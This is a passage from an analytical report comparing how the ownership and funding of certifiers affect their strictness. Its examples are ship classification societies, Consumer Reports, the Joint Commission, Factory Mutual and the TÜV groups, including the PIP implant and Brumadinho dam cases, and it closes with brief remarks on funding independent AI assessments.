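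In England, non-profit status has helped protect a society from liability. The Nicholas H put into port in 1986 with cracks in its hull. A surveyor from the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai first called for permanent repairs, then let the ship sail after temporary ones, and it sank within days. The cargo's owners sued the society, and in 1995 the House of Lords ruled that it owed them no duty of care. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, relied partly on the society being a non-profit body that worked for the collective welfare. If courts treat non-profit certifiers more leniently, the legal form that removes shareholders also reduces the fear of lawsuits, which might otherwise help keep the certifier strict.

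### Class-hopping

The Erika had moved from Bureau Veritas to RINA in 1998, the year before it sank. Owners change societies for many reasons, including price and service. Insurers worry about class-hopping, in which an owner leaves a society because it is strict.

Suppose a surveyor tells the owner of an old tanker to replace $2 million worth of corroded steel. If another society would accept half the repair, the owner saves $1 million by switching. The first society then loses a client to the more lenient one because its surveyor did the job properly. It cannot stop the owner from leaving, since IACS lists an owner's request among the grounds for withdrawing class.

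IACS members tried to deal with this through a transfer-of-class agreement, which is now a binding procedure for all of them. When a ship moves between members, the old society must tell the new one about the ship's survey record and any outstanding repairs. The owner must complete overdue surveys and repairs before the new society may issue its certificate. Repairs not yet due keep their original deadlines. The new society must also do its own survey, which is more demanding for older ships.

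In the example, the owner could no longer avoid the $2 million repair by switching societies after the surveyor had ordered it. The owner could still switch before the next special survey, hoping that a different surveyor would order less. The procedure makes societies share their existing findings, but it cannot make them equally strict in later surveys.

It also binds only the association's members. More than 50 organisations offer some form of ship classification, according to IACS, although its members class over 90% of the tonnage in international trade. An owner can switch to a society outside the association, at the risk of higher insurance premiums and more frequent port inspections.

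Expelling or refusing to admit lenient members gives the association more power over standards, but it can also shut out legitimate competitors. The European Commission investigated whether IACS was doing this and accepted binding commitments from the association in 2009. IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* sets out the commitments, which include a definition of a classification society and a process for outsiders to apply to join. IACS also agreed to give non-member societies access to its technical standards.

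### EU rules on recognised organisations

The EU had regulated societies that act for its member states since 1994. It tightened the law after the Erika and replaced it in 2009 with a regulation on the societies themselves and a directive on how governments use them. Regulation 391/2009 sets the conditions for recognition, several of which concern independence:

- Shipowners, shipbuilders and firms that equip, repair or operate ships must not control the society.
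- The society must not depend substantially on a single commercial enterprise for its revenue.
- Neither the society nor its surveyors may certify a ship if they have business, personal or family links to its owner or operator.

A separate code from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, bars a recognised organisation from designing, making, supplying, installing, owning or maintaining the items it certifies. A society may still earn advisory fees from a shipowner whose items it certifies, just as UL Solutions may advise the clients it certifies under a similar rule applied by its accreditors.

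The EU rules limit who may control a society but not what it may do with its profits, so Bureau Veritas can qualify as easily as DNV. ABS can qualify with shipowners on its board, provided they do not control it. Under these rules, shipowners still pay the societies that classify their ships. An owner who supplies 2% of a society's revenue is a valuable client, but the rule against depending on one client for revenue is aimed at much larger shares.

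Ship classification societies face stronger enforcement than most certifiers. The European Commission assesses each recognised society at least every two years. It can fine a society up to 5% of its average annual turnover from the work the regulation covers, and can withdraw its recognition. The societies must also maintain an independent body that audits and certifies their quality systems.

Under the accompanying directive, a member state that a court orders to pay compensation because of a society's gross negligence or deliberate act can recover the money from the society. For ordinary negligence, the state may cap the amount the society owes, but the cap must be at least €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for damage to property. These sums are small compared with the damages for the Erika.

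### Whether inspection results differ by ownership

Port authorities inspect foreign ships and can detain unsafe ones. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among European maritime authorities and Canada, combines the results into an annual table of recognised organisations. Each table covers three years and leaves out societies with fewer than 60 inspections. A detention counts against a society only if the inspectors find the society responsible for the defect, for example because its surveyor should have caught it.

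The method allows for luck. It starts from a benchmark of responsibility for detentions in 2% of inspections. A society with N inspections earns the top rating, "high", if its detentions fall below

0.02N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × N)

The last term is a margin for chance, chosen so that a society whose true rate was 2% would have about a 5% probability of doing this well. A society with 1,000 inspections can have at most 12 detentions, against an expected 20. With 10,000 inspections the limit is 176 against an expected 200, because chance variation is proportionally smaller in larger samples.

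In the table for 2021 to 2023, all four societies, including the investor-owned one and the non-profit, received the top rating, each with a rate well under 1%. Bureau Veritas had by then been a listed company for well over a decade, so its rating counts against any simple claim that outside shareholders ruin a certifier.

But the table cannot isolate the effect of ownership. Shipowners choose their societies, so the fleets differ in age, type, flag and quality of management. A society with many old coastal cargo ships will probably have more detentions than one with new gas carriers, even if its surveyors are stricter. The authorities also inspect risky ships more often, and they judge a ship's risk partly by its society's past rating. Since all four societies must satisfy the same association and EU law, any effect of ownership may be too small to show.

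The table is also a poor measure of the failures that matter most. A port inspection usually takes only hours, and inspectors seldom enter the ballast tanks of a loaded tanker, where corrosion like the Erika's can go unseen. Low detention rates are good evidence that a society catches visible defects, but much weaker evidence that its surveyors hold firm when an owner resists an expensive repair deep inside the hull.

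A fairer test would follow the same ships, or ships of the same age, type and flag, before and after a society changed owners, but the available cases are not very helpful. Lloyd's Register had no outside investors before or after 2012, and Bureau Veritas already belonged to an investor when it listed in 2007. The period from 2013 to 2017, when DNV had a large outside shareholder, comes closest to a real experiment, but it began with a merger that combined two fleets and two staffs of surveyors.

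## Side income at Consumer Reports and the Joint Commission

Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, and shipowners pay the societies that inspect their ships. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests cars and household products, gets most of its money from readers instead. For decades it also turned down several kinds of income that would have tied it to manufacturers. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, is also a non-profit, but hospitals pay for its inspections. It also controls an affiliate that sells them advice and, like UL Solutions, relies on a firewall to keep the advice separate from the inspections.

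### What Consumer Reports refuses

New York State chartered Consumer Reports in February 1936 as Consumers Union, and the organisation now goes by the name of its magazine. Its *Policies And Financials* quotes its founding purposes, which were to give consumers "information and counsel" on goods and services and to maintain laboratories.

Consumer Reports accepts no advertising, so a manufacturer can't punish a bad review by pulling its ads. It also accepts no free samples, which a manufacturer could pick from its best units. According to Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing*, staff or anonymous "secret shoppers" buy every product it rates at full price, where consumers shop. The shoppers buy goods that vary by region, such as food and house paint, around the country. Consumer Reports decides what to test, so a manufacturer can't avoid a rating by declining to take part.

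For most of its history, Consumer Reports also barred companies from mentioning its ratings in advertisements, even accurately. Its *No Commercial Use Policy* traces this restriction to a belief that consumers should see ratings in context. An advertiser would otherwise quote the praise and leave out the faults.

Paying members of Consumer Reports elect its board by voting on a slate that the board has chosen. Consumer Reports (2024) told prospective candidates that nominees must have no business ties that could reasonably affect their judgement, and that directors serve without pay. The organisation has about 4.6 million members, but 100 votes, in person or by proxy, make a quorum at a members' meeting.

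Consumer Reports' rules on advertising, samples and commercial use are policies and do not appear in *Our Bylaws* (2025). Adding them to the bylaws would give them limited protection, since two-thirds of the directors can amend the bylaws without asking the members.

### Enforcing the ban on other people's advertisements

Consumers Union often sued to keep its name out of advertisements. In *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. Theodore Hamm Brewing Co., Inc* (1970), Judge Zampano called its suit against a brewery "another in a long series of actions" against manufacturers.

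Consumers Union suffered an important defeat in 1983. Two television commercials for Regina vacuum cleaners quoted a Consumer Reports article without permission, although both disclaimed any endorsement, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Gen. Signal Corp*. Consumers Union sued for copyright infringement and won an order that October taking the commercials off the air. The appeal court lifted the order within months, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene, according to the case history in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. New Regina Corp* (1987). Judge Timbers, writing for the appeal court, treated the dispute as one about commercial free speech and fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without consent. Judge Oakes (1984), dissenting in *Consumers Union of United States, Inc.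 v. General Signal Corp*, objected that no court had previously let a manufacturer use such copyrighted research findings in its advertising.

Copyright was therefore a weak basis for stopping short, accurate quotations. Consumer Reports also relies on trademark law, false advertising law, and section 397 of New York's General Business Law, which forbids using a non-profit tester's name or results in advertising without its written consent. That statute restrains manufacturers but leaves Consumer Reports free to give its consent and charge for it.

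### From a ban to a licence

Consumer Reports began letting brands pay to reproduce its articles and ratings charts around 2016, according to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024). At first, brands could post whole articles and charts, including the criticisms and competitors' scores, on their websites and social media, but could not use them in advertisements. In 2020 it tried out paid licences for advertising, and in February 2021 Consumer Reports (2021) announced a "CR Recommended" mark that makers could put on packaging, websites and shop displays.

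The wording of the policy also changed. An earlier version, preserved in the *No Commercial Use Policy* of Consumerist, a blog that the organisation used to own, said that others could not use the published information in advertising. The present version adds "without our express written permission". The public explanation seems to have changed later. A subscriber commenting on Mouse Print's *Consumer Reports Relaxes Its Non-Commercialization Policy* (2024) reported that the magazine's August 2019 issue said Consumer Reports did not allow its name or content to be used for promotion, and that the September issue replaced this statement with a notice about licensing.

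By 2024 Kia and Nissan had both paid for licences to use the recommendation in advertisements. Kia's television commercial named four recommended models. A viewer who followed its QR code would learn that one of the four was among 153 recommended SUVs.

The licence has safeguards. Consumer Reports issues the rating before any maker can buy the mark. Advertisements must link to a summary that lists the product's faults as well as its strengths, and Consumer Reports says it will withdraw a recommendation if a product becomes unsafe or performs badly. These rules may not be enforced consistently, since Mouse Print found a dishwasher on Costco's website with a summary too small to read on a 24-inch monitor.

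Consumer Reports does not disclose current prices, but its licensing agent, YGS, published rates for the pilot. *License the CR Recommended Mark* offered six months' use on a maker's own website and social media for $7,500 per model, and on retailers' sites or in shops for $10,000 each. In 2024 the appliance maker LG featured 29 recommended products on its website. At the pilot's $7,500 rate, a year's licence for all 29 would come to $435,000, or less than 0.2% of what Consumer Reports takes in annually, though LG may well pay a different price.

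No single client on that scale could put much pressure on the testers, but licensing still creates a new incentive. Consumer Reports can sell the mark only for products it recommends, so a panel that lowered the bar for a recommendation would give the licensing staff more to sell. A manufacturer unhappy with its treatment could also let its licences lapse, a milder version of withdrawing advertising. The arrangement is still some way from client-pays, because a licence does not buy a rating and the manufacturer neither requests nor pays for the test.

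### Retail links, test data and advice

Consumer Reports also earns money when readers buy things. It discloses that its shopping service runs through Amazon and several companies that manage sales commissions, and that the car-buying site TrueCar pays a fee when a member buys from one of TrueCar's dealers. These commissions favour no particular brand if shops pay similar rates on all of them, but they reward articles that lead to a purchase over articles that tell readers to keep what they own.

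Selling test data brings Consumer Reports closer to manufacturers. Its CR Data Intelligence programme sells them subscriptions to findings from its tests and surveys, to help them improve products before release. An unofficial copy of the programme's *Solutions Overview* also lists "Advisory Services", in which Consumer Reports' experts work directly with manufacturers during product development. If the copy is accurate, Consumer Reports now sells some manufacturers help with products that it may later rate. Manufacturers do not need to buy this help to get a rating, but an expert who has advised on a design has some stake in its success.

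### What pays for the testing

The audited accounts in Consumer Reports' *Financial Statements* (2023) divide its operating revenue for the year to May 2023 as follows.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Website subscriptions and other digital products | $112.1m | 44.7% |
| Magazine and other print products | $79.8m | 31.8% |
| Contributions | $30.3m | 12.1% |
| Referral fees, licensing and test data | $21.5m | 8.6% |
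| Restricted gifts and grants spent that year | $7.0m | 2.8% |

Readers supplied about three-quarters of the total and donors most of the rest. Referral fees were the main part of the $21.5 million, which the accounts do not break down further. Licensing was probably also substantial, because it made up 24% of the bills Consumer Reports had yet to collect at year-end, compared with 26% for referral fees.

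Commercial income has grown while readership has slowly shrunk. Subscriptions and other sales fell from $223.3 million in the year to May 2022 to $208.3 million in the year to May 2025, and membership fell by about 5% in the last of those years, according to Consumer Reports' *Financials*. Consumer Reports lost $17.5 million on its operations in 2024 and roughly broke even in 2025. It has more than $360 million in investments, so it is hardly desperate for money. New grants varied between $2.6 million and $9.3 million a year, too little to replace the income from readers. Testing and reviewing costs more than $30 million a year.

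The bans on advertising and free samples therefore still stand, but brands can now buy licences for the commercial use that was once banned. It is unknown whether this has affected the ratings. A fair check would compare how the share of products recommended changed after 2020 for brands that bought licences and for brands that did not.

### How a private accreditor became part of Medicare

Unlike Consumer Reports, the Joint Commission was founded partly by the industry it judges. The American Hospital Association and four medical societies set it up in 1951 to take over a hospital inspection programme that surgeons had run since the 1910s. In 1965, the law that created Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, gave Joint Commission accreditation legal force. Hospitals had to meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare would pay them, and the law treated accredited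 hospitals as meeting most of those conditions. Officials call this "deemed status".

Few hospitals can survive without Medicare, so accreditation became nearly necessary for those that did not want a government inspection. A hospital can still choose to have state inspectors examine it free of charge on behalf of the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS).

For more than forty years, the Joint Commission's privilege was written into statute, so CMS had little power to revoke it. A 2008 law ended this, and since July 2010 the Joint Commission has needed CMS approval like any other accreditor. It now has competitors, including an American arm of DNV, the ship classification group. A hospital that finds one accreditor too strict can try another, just as a shipowner can switch classification societies.

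Hospitals pay the Joint Commission annual fees and a separate charge for each inspection, called a survey, which normally takes place about every three years. The hospitals' trade association, the American Hospital Association, also helped govern the Joint Commission. For decades, it and the other corporate members, which are medical and dental societies, filled most of the seats on the board, alongside nurses and members of the public.

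### The consulting affiliate and its firewall

In 1986 the Joint Commission set up a separate non-profit, now called Joint Commission Resources, to advise health care organisations. The affiliate sells consulting, training and publications, including help in preparing for accreditation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the arrangement in December 2006. It found that the two organisations had policies against sharing information about individual hospitals, so that surveyors would not know whether a hospital had bought advice. But it also found that the Joint Commission kept substantial control over the affiliate. GAO advised both organisations to keep checking that the firewall worked.

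A surveyor who does not know that a hospital is a consulting client cannot favour it for that reason. As at UL Solutions, the firewall does much less to reduce commercial pressure on the people in charge. That pressure can push them towards strictness as well as leniency, because strict and complicated standards frighten hospitals into buying help from the consulting arm.

### Surveys that missed serious deficiencies

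CMS checks accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of an accreditation survey. In July 2004 GAO published an analysis of 500 such checks, done between 2000 and 2002 at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. State inspectors found serious deficiencies, meaning failures to meet a Medicare condition, at 157 of the hospitals. The Joint Commission had found none at 123 of those 157. In total, it had missed 167 of the 241 deficiencies, or 69%.

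Changes in conditions within the 60 days and mistakes by state inspectors may explain some of the gap, but it is too large for them to explain most of it. In a 1999 report, the health department's inspector general had already concluded that the Joint Commission's surveys were unlikely to detect patterns of poor care. Neither report compared hospitals that bought advice with hospitals that did not, so neither shows that consulting caused the missed deficiencies. Fees from hospitals, short visits and a preference for coaching over policing are equally plausible causes.

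### Whether accredited hospitals have better results

Lam, Figueroa and colleagues asked in the *BMJ* in 2018 whether accreditation made a difference to patients. They compared 3,337 accredited hospitals, including 2,847 accredited by the Joint Commission, with 1,063 that state inspectors had reviewed. Using Medicare records for about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over, they measured deaths and readmissions within 30 days for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, adjusting for how ill the patients were.

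| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03, which did not meet the stricter threshold the researchers had set in advance. The lower medical readmissions met it, as did the slightly better patient ratings at state-reviewed hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

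Hospitals choose how to be inspected, and those that rely on state inspectors tend to be small and rural, so differences in patients and staffing could hide a benefit of accreditation or create a false one. Every hospital in the study also had to meet the same Medicare conditions, so the results compare two kinds of inspection and don't show how much worse hospitals might be with none. Still, they are evidence against paying extra for Joint Commission accreditation to reduce deaths.

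### The federal proposal to limit consulting

CMS asked for public comment on accreditors' consulting businesses in December 2018, after press reports that hospitals with serious violations had kept their accreditation. On 15 February 2024 it proposed a rule that would bar accreditors and their affiliates from selling consulting to a hospital before its first survey, in the 12 months before a repeat survey, or in response to a complaint about the hospital. Under the proposal, a hospital on a three-year cycle could still buy advice from its accreditor's affiliate for about two years in every three.

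Accreditors answered that firewalls already kept consulting and surveys separate, that hospitals improve when they can buy help from people who know the standards, and that nobody had shown that consulting changed survey results. The last point is fair, but accreditors hold most of the evidence that could settle it. An outsider would need to know which hospitals had bought advice to compare what surveyors and state inspectors found there.

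CMS had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Medicare law normally allows three years between a proposal and a final rule, which would put the deadline in February 2027.

### A self-imposed ban compared with a firewall

Outsiders can police a ban much more easily than a firewall. Mouse Print learned of the Kia commercial because a reader saw it on television and took it for a breach of the old policy. A patient could not notice that a Joint Commission surveyor had heard about a consulting contract, because that kind of breach leaves traces only inside the organisation. Unlike a firewall, a ban also removes the income.

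A ban that an organisation imposes on itself lasts only as long as its leaders want it. Consumer Reports needed nobody's permission to start selling licences, and the New York statute that had helped it keep advertisers away then helped make its consent worth buying. AI evaluators that refuse payment from developers as a matter of policy could also drop that policy whenever their leaders chose. The Joint Commission's firewall has stayed in place since the 1980s, but it is a far easier rule to keep because it never required anyone to give up money. CMS can also tighten the firewall from outside, and Congress could impose a ban like the one it placed on auditors of listed companies, who cannot sell many kinds of advice to the companies they audit.

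The two organisations differ in too many other ways for the contrast between them to isolate the effect of their rules. Consumer Reports could afford to refuse manufacturers' money because millions of readers paid for its reviews, and it relaxed the rule on commercial use as it lost readers to other media. Patients have never paid the Joint Commission, so if it gave up consulting it would depend even more on fees from hospitals.

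## Inspection by mutuals at Factory Mutual and the TÜV associations

When a mutual fire insurer misses a fault in a factory and the factory burns down, the other factories it insures pay for the damage through their premiums, so they have a direct financial reason to want strict inspection. Hospitals do not have to pay for the harm when the Joint Commission misses a fault in another hospital. Factory Mutual, an American insurer that now trades as FM, has worked as a mutual since 1835. Germany's TÜV groups, which inspect cars and certify products around the world, grew out of similar associations of boiler owners, but most of their customers are no longer members.

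### How shared losses encourage strict inspection

Suppose ten factories form a mutual, so that their premiums cover each other's losses. Each has a 1% chance per year of a fire costing $1 million, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year. Ignoring running costs, each pays a premium of $10,000. Then one factory stops maintaining its sprinklers, which saves it $30,000 a year but raises its chance of a fire to 10%. Its expected loss is now $100,000, and everyone's premium almost doubles.

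| Situation | Expected losses | Cost of inspection | Premium per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten careful factories | $100,000 | nothing | $10,000 |
| One of the ten is careless | $190,000 | nothing | $19,000 |
| Inspectors make it repair its sprinklers | $100,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| The mutual expels it and inspects the other nine | $90,000 | $18,000 | $12,000 |

Without inspection, the careless factory gains $21,000, because it saves $30,000 and pays only $9,000 more in premiums. The other nine together pay an extra $81,000, so they would gladly spend $2,000 each on inspectors and would want them to be strict. If the inspectors ignored the bad sprinklers, the mutual would keep a member who pays $19,000 but brings expected losses of $100,000. The imaginary kettle certifier had the opposite incentive, since it stood to lose $170,000 by failing a client's kettle.

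The mutual could charge a careless factory more instead of expelling it, but it would still need inspections to find out which factories were careless.

Most of this incentive comes from selling insurance, since an insurer with outside shareholders also loses money when a factory burns. Mutual ownership mainly determines who benefits from preventing fires. It also works less well as the mutual grows. In a mutual of ten, each member bears a tenth of any loss and can watch the other nine, but with a thousand members each bears only a thousandth, so they have little reason to supervise each other and must rely on the mutual's staff.

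### Factory Mutual from 1835 to FM

Zachariah Allen fitted his Rhode Island textile mill with unusually good fire precautions, but his insurer refused to lower his premium. In 1835 he and other mill owners set up their own insurer, the Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company. According to the biographical article *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, the company's executives inspected the mills themselves at first, and specialist engineers took over as membership grew. The inspectors' findings on the causes of fires led to the Factory Mutual Laboratories, which began testing sprinklers and other equipment in 1886, eight years before Underwriters Laboratories signed its first report.

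Mill owners elsewhere founded similar mutuals, and these worked together as the Factory Mutual System. FM's *Our history* credits inspection and fire prevention with dramatically reducing losses. This is the company's own account, and if the mutuals admitted only careful mills, they would have had fewer fires than other insurers even if inspection had no effect.

The Factory Mutual system had consolidated from forty companies (42 by FM's count) to three by mid-1999, according to the Rhode Island Department of Business Regulation's *Report on Examination of Factory Mutual Insurance Company* (2024). The last three shared a group of inspectors while competing for the same customers, and they merged on 1 July 1999. Zenofsky (1999), a public relations consultant at the new company, wrote that it could insure larger risks and pass its savings on to customers.

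FM's policyholders still own it, and most of them are large American corporations. Each member has one vote while its policy lasts, regardless of how much it pays in premiums. FM can also issue policies that carry no membership. Apart from the chairman, vice chairman and president, every director must represent a policyholder. At the end of 2022, the thirteen-member board included executives from Disney, Textron and Emerson Electric. Most of the people who oversee FM's inspectors therefore come from companies that those inspectors visit. Such a director might prefer a lenient report on his own company's factory but would want strict reports on other companies' factories.

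Around 2000 several large American life insurers, including MetLife and Prudential, converted from mutuals to investor-owned companies. Conversion can raise capital and lets an insurer pay its managers in shares. FM probably had less need of new capital, because the merger had pooled the reserves of three companies and it buys reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to cover part of its largest losses. Its members, a few thousand large companies that buy engineering advice along with their insurance, can also supervise an insurer much better than millions of households with life policies can. Hansmann's theory predicts customer ownership in such a case. But FM's members could still be tempted to convert, because present policyholders normally receive the shares, including the value of reserves that earlier members built up.

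### What FM Approvals earns from manufacturers

FM also owns a certifier, FM Approvals, which tests products such as sprinklers, fire doors and roofing. Manufacturers pay for the testing, so the arrangement is client-pays. From 2018 to 2022, FM Approvals paid its parent between $15 million and $22.9 million a year, or $98.6 million in total, according to the Rhode Island Department of Business Regulation. These payments were distributions after costs, so the fees manufacturers paid were presumably much higher.

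FM can lose far more from a bad approval than it earns from the testing fee, since an unreliable sprinkler could be installed in several policyholders' warehouses. Under its 2022 reinsurance programme, the group could bear up to $300 million of a single loss before its main excess-of-loss cover began to pay. That is equal to about fifteen years of distributions from FM Approvals.

This also protects people who have no policy with FM, because a manufacturer sells the same sprinkler to insured and uninsured buildings alike. The protection is weaker for products that FM's own policyholders seldom use. FM has some commercial interest in promoting its mark, because recommending approved products to its policyholders creates demand for its own tests. But if it recommended a bad product, its policyholders would share the cost of the fires.

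### From boiler associations to TÜV groups

German inspection associations began with a brewery explosion in Mannheim in January 1865. On 6 January 1866, a group of 22 companies founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, according to TÜV SÜD (2016), which traces its origin to that association. Boiler operators and shipping companies in Hamburg founded a similar body in 1869, according to TÜV Nord, another of today's groups. Both associations followed an English model, the Manchester Steam Users Association.

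A boiler explosion could kill the owner's workers and wreck the building, so members had good reason to want their own boilers inspected. The Mannheim association also insured boilers, which gave each member a stake in the others' safety. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*, membership was voluntary, but the association's inspections worked well enough that the state gave up its own.

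The authorities then wanted independent inspection of more and more equipment, and the associations took on lifts, pressure vessels, power plants and, from the start of the twentieth century, motor vehicles. According to TÜV Rheinland's own history, 80 boiler operators in the Rhineland joined together in 1877 to form a regional inspection association. In 1936 it took the name Technischer Überwachungsverein ("technical inspection association"), from which the groups get the initials TÜV.

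As the TÜV associations' work expanded, most of their customers were no longer members. A motorist whose car fails inspection has no vote in the association and does not help pay the cost of other motorists' accidents. TÜV Rheinland alone now inspects just under ten million vehicles a year and does not insure them.

Towards the end of the twentieth century, the regional associations merged into larger groups and moved their business into companies with shares. TÜV Rheinland's company belongs to an association, and TÜV SÜD's belongs to an association and a foundation. Neither company has outside shareholders. UL's charity made a similar move in 2012, when it transferred certification to a subsidiary, but it has since sold shares in the business to investors.

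The TÜV groups kept their monopoly on some public tasks and lost it on others. In western Germany, the regional TÜV is still the only organisation that can conduct driving tests. Other approved organisations have competed for ordinary car inspections since around 1990, and Germany later opened the inspection of boilers, lifts and other hazardous equipment to competition. The groups also expanded abroad and into commercial work. By 2016, TÜV SÜD had more than 22,600 employees and sold testing, inspection, certification and consulting, according to CIE Online's *TÜV SÜD is celebrating their 150th anniversary this year*.

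### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold about half a million defective silicone breast implants from 2001 to 2010 and exported 84% of its output, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026). PIP filled the implants with cheap industrial silicone, which made them more likely to rupture.

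PIP needed a European safety mark to sell its implants. EU law requires devices of this kind to be checked by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do this work. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. PIP chose a subsidiary of TÜV Rheinland, which reviewed the implant's design documents and audited PIP's manufacturing procedures.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) sets out the company's defence. PIP always said that it used the approved gel, gave auditors extensive paperwork to support this, and hid all evidence that it used another material. The certifier's legal task was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates when the fraud came to light in March 2010 and filed a criminal complaint. French criminal courts convicted PIP's managers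 of fraud and recognised TÜV Rheinland as one of the victims, a finding that became final in 2018.

A certifier that is a victim of fraud can still have been careless, and the civil courts have spent more than a decade considering whether TÜV Rheinland was. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in July 2015, but France's Cour de cassation overturned that ruling in October 2018 and ordered a new hearing (Hielard and Taix, 2018).

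Between those two decisions, in February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. TÜV Rheinland relies on this part of the ruling. But the court added that a notified body must take all necessary steps if it has evidence that a device may not comply with the rules (Wery, 2017, *Dispositif médical non conforme*).

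The case therefore depends heavily on whether TÜV Rheinland had a warning sign. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that it did. PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made, and the judges held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. An auditor could have found the mismatch by comparing purchase records with production figures, without cutting open an implant. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each claimant, and that more than 13,000 women were due to receive money.

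Other French appeal courts reached different results that year, and in May 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned several of their judgments in whole or in part and sent the matter to a court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland presents this as another step in an unfinished dispute, but Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* says the court confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. Later rulings favoured the women. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the Cour de cassation held in two 2024 decisions that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections or followed up on suspicious facts.

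On 29 January 2026, the commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, for a total of at most about €17 million. Earlier payments had been advances while doctors assessed the women's injuries. The women's lawyer expects a series of similar decisions over the following two years.

### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a mining waste dam collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, at an iron ore mine owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The mud killed 272 people, counting two unborn children. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable four months earlier.

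Brazil required a specialist auditor's declaration of stability twice a year, and a dam without one had to stop operating. Vale needed the declaration and was also paying the engineers who could refuse it. The claimants argue that a refusal would have led to evacuations and warnings.

State prosecutors say the declaration was false. According to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026), they obtained internal emails from May 2018 suggesting that Brazilian staff and a German manager knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) reports that, in documents the claimants cite, employees warned that TÜV SÜD could lose contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam. If that is accurate, it is an unusually direct example of the weakness of having clients pay their certifiers.

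TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says that the declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards, that the dam was stable when its engineers signed them, and that a government inspection in November 2018 found no safety problem. It also says that nobody has conclusively established a causal link between its certification and the dam's collapse. The German parent company adds that it took no part in issuing the declarations.

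No court had ruled on TÜV SÜD's liability by early December 2026. The main civil case began in Munich in October 2019, and 1,456 relatives and survivors, together with two municipalities, now seek more than €600 million. The judges must apply Brazilian law, so they spent three days in May 2026 questioning an expert on it. In December they began hearing from two Brazilian engineers and a German one, partly to establish how much the German knew.

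The first day's evidence did not clearly favour either side. A Brazilian engineer testified that he had not discussed technical questions with his German colleague, according to Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. But the news agency dpa-AFX reported that he said staff regarded the German as a kind of superior. The claimants' lawyer said that Brazilian staff had shown the German engineer a presentation about their concerns directly before the decision to certify the dam. A judgment is unlikely before 2027.

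The criminal cases are also unfinished. A trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD employees opened in Brazil in February 2026, on charges that include 272 counts of homicide. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019. They had brought no charges by 1 December 2026 and have until January 2029 to do so, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement from ECCHR, a human rights group that supported the criminal complaint. A Brazilian court has barred TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in the country. The company had stopped offering dam safety inspections by 2021, according to Claims Journal (2021).

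### Whether the associations restrained their companies

The owners of TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD could not profit from rumours of a good quarter by selling shares, and no outside investor was pressing either company for dividends. Both companies still faced commercial pressure, which can give a certifier a reason to do less work even if it pays no dividends. The warnings about Vale, if the claimants describe them correctly, came from employees who feared losing a client, and employees of a listed certifier might have written the same emails. In the PIP case, the French courts criticised TÜV Rheinland for not looking hard enough.

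The associations' members also had little to lose directly, since they did not have PIP implants, live below the dam or insure anyone who did. A failure could reduce the value of their company and damage the TÜV name, but shareholders in UL Solutions or Bureau Veritas face the same kind of loss. Members have a vote over the company, but a German member has little reason to spend the time or acquire the knowledge needed to use it to supervise engineers in Brazil.

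The implant and dam failures show how little remained of the original arrangement by the time the TÜV groups were certifying such products and structures. The Mannheim brewers and manufacturers inspected boilers that could kill their own workers, and they shared the cost when one exploded. Their successors sell inspections to clients who are not members, in places where the members have no property. Two failures cannot show that the TÜV groups are worse than other certifiers, because the groups carry out millions of inspections a year and a fair comparison would need failure rates for similar work under different owners.

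*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) offers the Mannheim association as a model for AI assessors. It proposes a common fund to pay for the assessments, but not the shared insurance that made the association's members care about each other's boilers.

### Harm to people outside the mutual

Even a mutual that still insures its members protects outsiders only incidentally. FM sells first-party property cover, which pays a factory's owner for damage to the factory and for lost business, so it has no direct reason to prevent harm that leaves its members' property intact.

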